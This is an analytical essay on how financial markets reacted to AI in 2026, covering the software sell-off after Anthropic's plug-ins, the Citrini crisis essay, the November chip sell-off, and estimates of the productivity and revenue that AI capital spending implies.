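Journalists covering a sell-off name the shares that fell furthest, which makes the AI explanation look stronger than it is. Green, Li and Papanikolaou used a fairer test, classifying companies by their products before looking at returns. They found that companies with digitally deliverable products underperformed around the plug-ins' launch, which is the best evidence that product exposure mattered. But the finding concerns a single launch, and software companies have a lot in common besides their exposure to AI.

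The headline figure for the sell-off is less convincing as evidence of the plug-ins' effect. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell for six straight days, losing $830 billion, but the fall began before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Microsoft alone lost more than $350 billion on 29 January, after its quarterly results disappointed investors, so about two-fifths of the total had another immediate cause. Shares in the German software company SAP were also falling after disappointing news of its own, according to a report carried by bbc.bm (2026), which calls the plug-ins "one trigger".

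Some analysts doubted from the start that large companies would soon replace their software. One quoted in Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) thought security concerns would prevent it. On 24 February, Anthropic announced plug-ins that worked with products from companies such as Salesforce and Docusign instead of bypassing them, and software shares recovered some of their losses.

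By August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had called the sell-off a misguided panic. In October, software shares reached their highest level of the year as earnings forecasts rose (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). The recovery shows that investors became less worried, but the risk may still have been real in February, when nobody knew how quickly customers would switch or how well software companies would adapt.

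### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 co-written with Alap Shah. In the scenario, AI succeeds so well that it causes an economic collapse, with the S&P 500 down 38% and unemployment at 10.2% (Lichtenberg 2026).

The argument starts with companies replacing office workers with AI. Each company saves money, but laid-off workers spend less, which reduces other companies' sales. Those companies then use still more AI to cut costs. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes how the trouble then spreads to finance. Well-paid borrowers struggle to pay their mortgages, in a $13 trillion market, and companies start to default on private credit (loans made directly by investment funds).

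The next day, the Dow Jones index fell by 821 points, or about 1.7%. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, attributes this fall to the essay, along with falls of nearly 13% at IBM, 9% at the investment firm KKR and 6.6% at DoorDash. If the essay caused the Dow's entire fall, and a crisis would cut share prices by 38%, then investors raised their estimate of its probability by about 4.5 percentage points.

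The essay was probably only one cause of the week's fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says only that it "partly caused" the fall, and President Trump had announced a higher global tariff over the weekend. IBM had a separate problem, because Anthropic said on the Monday that Claude could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language still common on IBM's machines. KKR's fall fits the essay better, because the firm invests in private credit.

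In a small event study of the same days, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares eight companies that maintain and modernize old computer systems with 16 financial firms that use such systems and seven other technology firms. From 23 to 25 February, shares in the eight companies returned 2.6 percentage points less than the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. This suggests that investors distinguished between business models instead of selling everything connected with AI. However, eight companies in one line of business tend to rise and fall together, and the three days also include the essay, the tariff news and Anthropic's announcement of partnerships with software companies.

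If the essay did move prices, the reaction is hard to reconcile with the efficient market hypothesis, because the essay was openly fictional and contained no new data. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. More charitably, the essay may have connected known facts in a way some investors had not considered. It could also have given nervous investors a reason to expect others to sell.

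Economists' main objection to Citrini's scenario was that productivity booms have historically increased growth (Cingari 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that Citrini's essay broke basic rules of economic accounting. Whatever AI produces becomes somebody's income, so if workers earn less, the owners of AI must earn more.

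Spending would collapse only if those owners saved the money and nobody invested it. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and spend it all, while owners earn 40 and spend half. Consumption is 80, and investment is the other 20. If AI moves 20 from workers to owners, consumption falls to 70, and investment has to rise to 30 to keep every worker and machine busy. Normally, interest rates would fall until companies wanted to invest that much. The spiral can begin only if rates can't fall far enough or quickly enough, or if companies see too few worthwhile projects.

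That makes Citrini's scenario unlikely but not impossible. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Xupeng Chen (2026) models a similar spiral and finds that the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it and how quickly new work appears for people who lose their jobs. Fear of such a spiral, like the fear of lost wages in Maresca's model, could lower long-term yields even as AI improved.

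### The fall of 5 November 2026

A much larger fall came in November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections. The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its worst day since the tariff announcements of April 2025, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) puts the loss at $3.2 trillion. In late-morning trading, Nvidia was down by over 7%, AMD by over 15% and the data-centre company CoreWeave by 14.9%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026).

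Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, and most other reporters blamed the fall in share prices on the Democrats' midterm victories, which made a pause in building data centres more likely. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chip sales, even if AI models kept improving and customers kept using them.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. On 4 November, the day after the vote, the S&P 500 had its best day in three months, but chip shares fell on both days. The election therefore explains the fall in chip shares better than the sudden reversal in the rest of the market. AP also mentions high borrowing costs and long-standing fears of a bubble, but neither was new that day.

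Company news also moved share prices. Qualcomm fell by about 12% after reporting weak sales of smartphone chips. AppLovin rose by over 30% on strong results, even though AI shares in general were falling sharply.

Within the software industry, the February pattern partly reversed. Moadel (2026), in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*, reports that the year's best-performing software shares fell furthest, while those that had done badly barely moved. Companies threatened by AI would hold up better than the rest if investors expected slower progress in AI, but also if frightened investors sold whatever had risen most.

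Three weeks later, chip and software shares had performed about equally well since the start of the year, according to the Arabic-language Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026). An investor who had bought chip makers and sold software companies short in January would have made large gains and then lost them.

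## What AI investment and aggregate share valuations imply about expected growth

Companies' spending on AI equipment reveals something about their expectations, because it will pay off only if customers buy a great deal of AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital expenditure (buildings and equipment) in 2022 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this increase to estimate how much managers think AI's productivity has risen. The estimate implies faster growth than many economists expect, but far less than 30% a year.

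### From spending to expected productivity

Companies keep buying servers until the last one earns only what it costs to own, which is the return investors require plus the value the server loses as it ages. Wachter and Wachter set the required return at 15% a year and the loss of value at 25%, so $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year.

If AI becomes more productive, every server earns more and companies want more of them. In the model, the AI sector's output is

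output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

where *K* is its capital and *z* its productivity. With this formula, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to *z*. Wachter and Wachter call a sudden, rare jump in *z* a boom, and they infer its size from how much equipment companies buy.

They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies must have owned $620 billion of it. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which fits a boom that multiplies productivity by about 2.7. In such a boom, companies would spend $155 billion replacing old equipment and $1,047 billion expanding the stock to $1,667 billion. They would spend a total of $1,250 billion over the next three years to replace a quarter of this larger stock each year.

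The spending forecasts have held up so far. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October the four largest spenders expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, more than the $690 billion that Wachter and Wachter assumed for the same four.

The estimate of 2.7 depends on several simplifications. It assumes companies expanded all at once in 2024, although most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, when less of the equipment has had time to wear out. Adding up the yearly figures gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original. If equipment lost only 15% of its value a year, the same method would give a boom of 2.2.

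The model also leaves out ordinary growth in the AI sector. The five companies' capital spending was already rising quickly before ChatGPT. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts it at about $97 billion in 2020. Some of the later increase might have happened without any jump in AI's productivity.

### Output, interest rates and the equity premium

In the model, the AI sector produces about 3% of the economy's output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds only about 5% to GDP once companies have built the extra capital. Wachter and Wachter cite a far smaller estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

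Larger effects require further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a boom in 2029 and the same chance in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because the spending data imply it. The table gives the results, including changes in interest rates and the equity premium for a risk aversion of 3.

| Scenario | Probability | AI share of output | GDP added by AI | Change in safe rate | Change in equity premium |
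|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further boom) | 25% | 8% | 5% | +0.2 points | +0.03 points |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 19% | 20% | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 39% | 58% | +0.6 points | +0.6 points |
| AI is the whole economy | – | 100% | – | +0.5 points | +3.1 points |

Only the first row follows from the spending alone. Even the "singularity" adds just under 7% a year when spread over 2024 to 2030, less than a quarter of the growth Chow and colleagues require for transformative AI. The three-percentage-point rise in the equity premium reported in the paper's abstract applies only in the last row, where AI has taken over the economy.

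The safe rate rises so little partly because the growth comes in rare jumps. In the model, there is a 4% chance of a boom each year after 2030. In the last row, each boom raises consumption by 93%, which adds 3.7 percentage points to expected annual growth. But a small chance of a large boom lowers a safe bond's value only slightly, so with a risk aversion of 1 the rate rises by only about two points. More risk-averse investors give less weight to the good outcome, so the rate rises even less.

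Government bond yields could rise even less. Wachter and Wachter estimate that if AI added two percentage points to growth, a lower risk of default could take 20 to 40 basis points off Treasury yields.

### The revenue that AI spending needs

A simpler calculation asks how much revenue a year's spending has to bring in. The equal annual payment that recovers an investment over *n* years, with a return of *r*, is

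payment = investment × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

To return 10% a year, $100 of chips must earn about $32 a year if they last four years, or about $23 a year if they last six.

The useful life of AI chips is disputed. Technology companies used to write off servers over three or four years, but most have since extended this to five to six years, which raises their reported profits. Alphabet still uses six years for most servers, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon shortened the period from six years back to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI technology was changing so fast.

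The next table applies the formula to the $755 billion forecast for 2026. Following Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of data centre costs, it assumes that two-thirds goes on computing equipment and one-third on buildings and power supply. It also assumes that the buildings and power supply last 20 years, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take half of the revenue.

| Useful life of computing equipment | Annual revenue for a 10% return | Annual revenue for a 15% return |
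|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $460 billion | $520 billion |
| 4 years | $380 billion | $430 billion |
| 6 years | $290 billion | $350 billion |

These figures cover one year's spending. If the equipment lasts four years, the combined spending from 2024 to 2027 would have to generate about $1.2 trillion a year to earn a 10% return.

Current AI revenue is much lower. Microsoft's AI business was earning revenue of $37 billion a year by March 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Google's cloud division doubled its quarterly revenue to $31 billion over twelve months, an increase of roughly $60 billion a year (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). At annual rates, these sums come to about $130 billion, some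 of it counted twice because AI developers rent computers from cloud companies.

The total leaves out other AI businesses and the extra advertising that AI helps to sell. Some of the capital spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, is unrelated to AI. Even so, revenue would probably have to grow several times over before the equipment wears out. It is growing fast enough to make that possible, but revenue that arrives late has to be larger, because older chips will have lost their value by then.

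Consultancies reach similar conclusions with different methods. Gartner estimates that data centres need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 and will receive at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, 2026). Bain estimates that the AI industry will need to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031 (The National, *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031*, 2026). In a Columbia Business School model, the AI capacity built in the United States by 2032 needs $3.55 trillion in annual revenue (EconoTimes, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 2026).

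If companies do earn such sums, AI will be one of the world's largest industries. But $6 trillion is only about 5% of what the world economy produces today, and some of it would replace money that customers already spend on other things.

### What share prices require

In May 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about 94 times their annual dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Under the price-dividend formula, the yield equals the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. Wachter and Wachter add a 5% equity premium to a real bond yield of 2.7% and get a required return of about 8%. Investors must then expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation, forever. The model's 4% annual chance of a boom after 2030 also comes from this calculation.

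Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the implied growth. Companies return money by buying back shares as well as by paying dividends, and buybacks raise the dividend per share even if total profits don't grow. The table shows the growth in total payouts that the same share prices would imply if buybacks were zero or as large as dividends.

| Real return investors require | Growth implied by dividends alone | Growth implied if buybacks equal dividends |
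|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 6% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

Profits growing at 7% would eventually exceed the whole economy's output unless the economy grew as fast. At 2.9%, investors would need to expect little more than normal growth, and the implied chance of a boom would fall from 4% to under 2% a year. Nobody can observe the return investors require, so nobody can tell from aggregate share prices alone which growth rate they expect. In Caballero's model, saving by wealthy owners lowers the required return in the long run, which would justify high valuations even if fast growth did not last.

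Future profits have to justify most of a private AI company's price. Suppose investors value one at $1 trillion and require a return of 15% a year. If it pays no dividends, it has to be worth $2 trillion in five years. At 25 times annual profit, it would then need to earn $80 billion a year, which would take $320 billion in revenue at a 25% profit margin. That is about ten times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Reaching it in five years would require revenue growth of nearly 60% a year, much slower than Anthropic's fourteenfold increase over the previous year.

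Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public also shows how uncertain such valuations are. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, although $72.4 billion of this came from changes in fair value that used no cash (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, points to $441 billion of commitments, more than 13 years of revenue at the first-half rate. An investor who pays a high price is betting that revenue will keep growing quickly enough to meet these commitments.

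### Error, competition and cheap credit

Wachter and Wachter's method measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need. In slides for a talk on the paper, Wachter and Wachter say that if managers are too optimistic, the estimate is an upper limit on the true productivity gain from AI. In the paper, they argue that the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that companies earn no more than their required return.

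Investors do not always share managers' optimism. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts, and growth in search revenue had slowed, which partly revived fears that AI would take business from Google's search engine.

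Those fears may also lead firms to invest. Suppose Alphabet invests $100 billion in AI only to stop a rival from taking $40 billion a year of its search profits. The investment meets Wachter and Wachter's 40% test, but Alphabet's profits stay the same and the economy need not grow.

Companies competing for the same market can also spend more in total than it is worth. If four companies each think they have a 50% chance of winning all of a $1 trillion market, each will spend up to $500 billion, for a total of up to $2 trillion. To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gains range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Each company would therefore have to expect a large boom, but the calculation does not show that all their expectations could come true together.

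The companies' plans also depend on one another. Wachter and Wachter's forecast for Amazon in 2027 relies partly on contracts to supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two cannot raise or earn enough money to pay, Amazon will have built capacity for demand that does not exist. Their commitments and Amazon's spending are therefore not independent signs that AI will be profitable.

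Cheap credit alone is a less convincing explanation. In the model, cutting the required return from 15% to 10% makes companies want 22% more capital, whereas the spending data imply an increase of about 170%. The required return would have to fall to about −4% to explain the whole increase, because equipment also loses a quarter of its value each year, a cost that cheaper credit doesn't reduce. Long-term real interest rates have also risen during the boom.

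Borrowing has nevertheless allowed companies to spend more than their own cash would cover. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow (the money left after investment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside investors to finance about half of AI spending, mostly through debt. Lenders were then demanding unusually little compensation for risk. By November 2026, the Bank expected the large cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of bonds that year, more than twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). A wider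 count of AI debt had already reached about $450 billion by October (Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026)).

Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. The Bank estimated their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Many companies also use separate legal entities to own and finance data centres, which makes it harder for lenders to see who would bear any losses.

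The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is becoming more likely to spread to others. It also says that AI investment has supported global growth and may be pushing up real interest rates. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned that late profits could be a danger as well as disappointing ones (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). A heavily indebted company could default even if its AI forecasts eventually proved right. These warnings concern what would happen if expectations changed, and do not require the Bank to judge whether expectations are too high.

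### How high profits can coexist with modest growth

Investors can place a high value on AI profits that are small compared with the economy. If they expected a few companies to earn an extra $500 billion a year and valued the shares at 25 times profit, the companies' market value would rise by $12.5 trillion, but the extra profit would be only about 1.6% of US GDP.

Much of that profit could come from other people's income. Suppose businesses pay AI companies $1.2 trillion a year for work that used to cost $1.5 trillion in wages. That is roughly the revenue that the spending from 2024 to 2027 requires. If the displaced workers all find equally productive jobs, the economy produces at most $1.5 trillion more, or about 5% of US GDP. Spread over ten years, this adds half a percentage point to annual growth. If the workers find no new jobs, output hardly changes, and the wages they lost go to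 AI companies and their customers.

Railways show that even an enormous investment boom can accompany ordinary growth. Wachter and Wachter report that US track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and that the country later abandoned roughly 63% of it. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, which is growth of about 1.7% a year. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the AI buildout will average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the railways or any other major US investment boom. Companies could still earn their money back even if the economy grew at an ordinary rate.

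Managers' own forecasts do not require much more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years, or about 3% of current US GDP. Fitzgerald, who counts how often the companies mention superintelligence when they report results, found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet that quarter.
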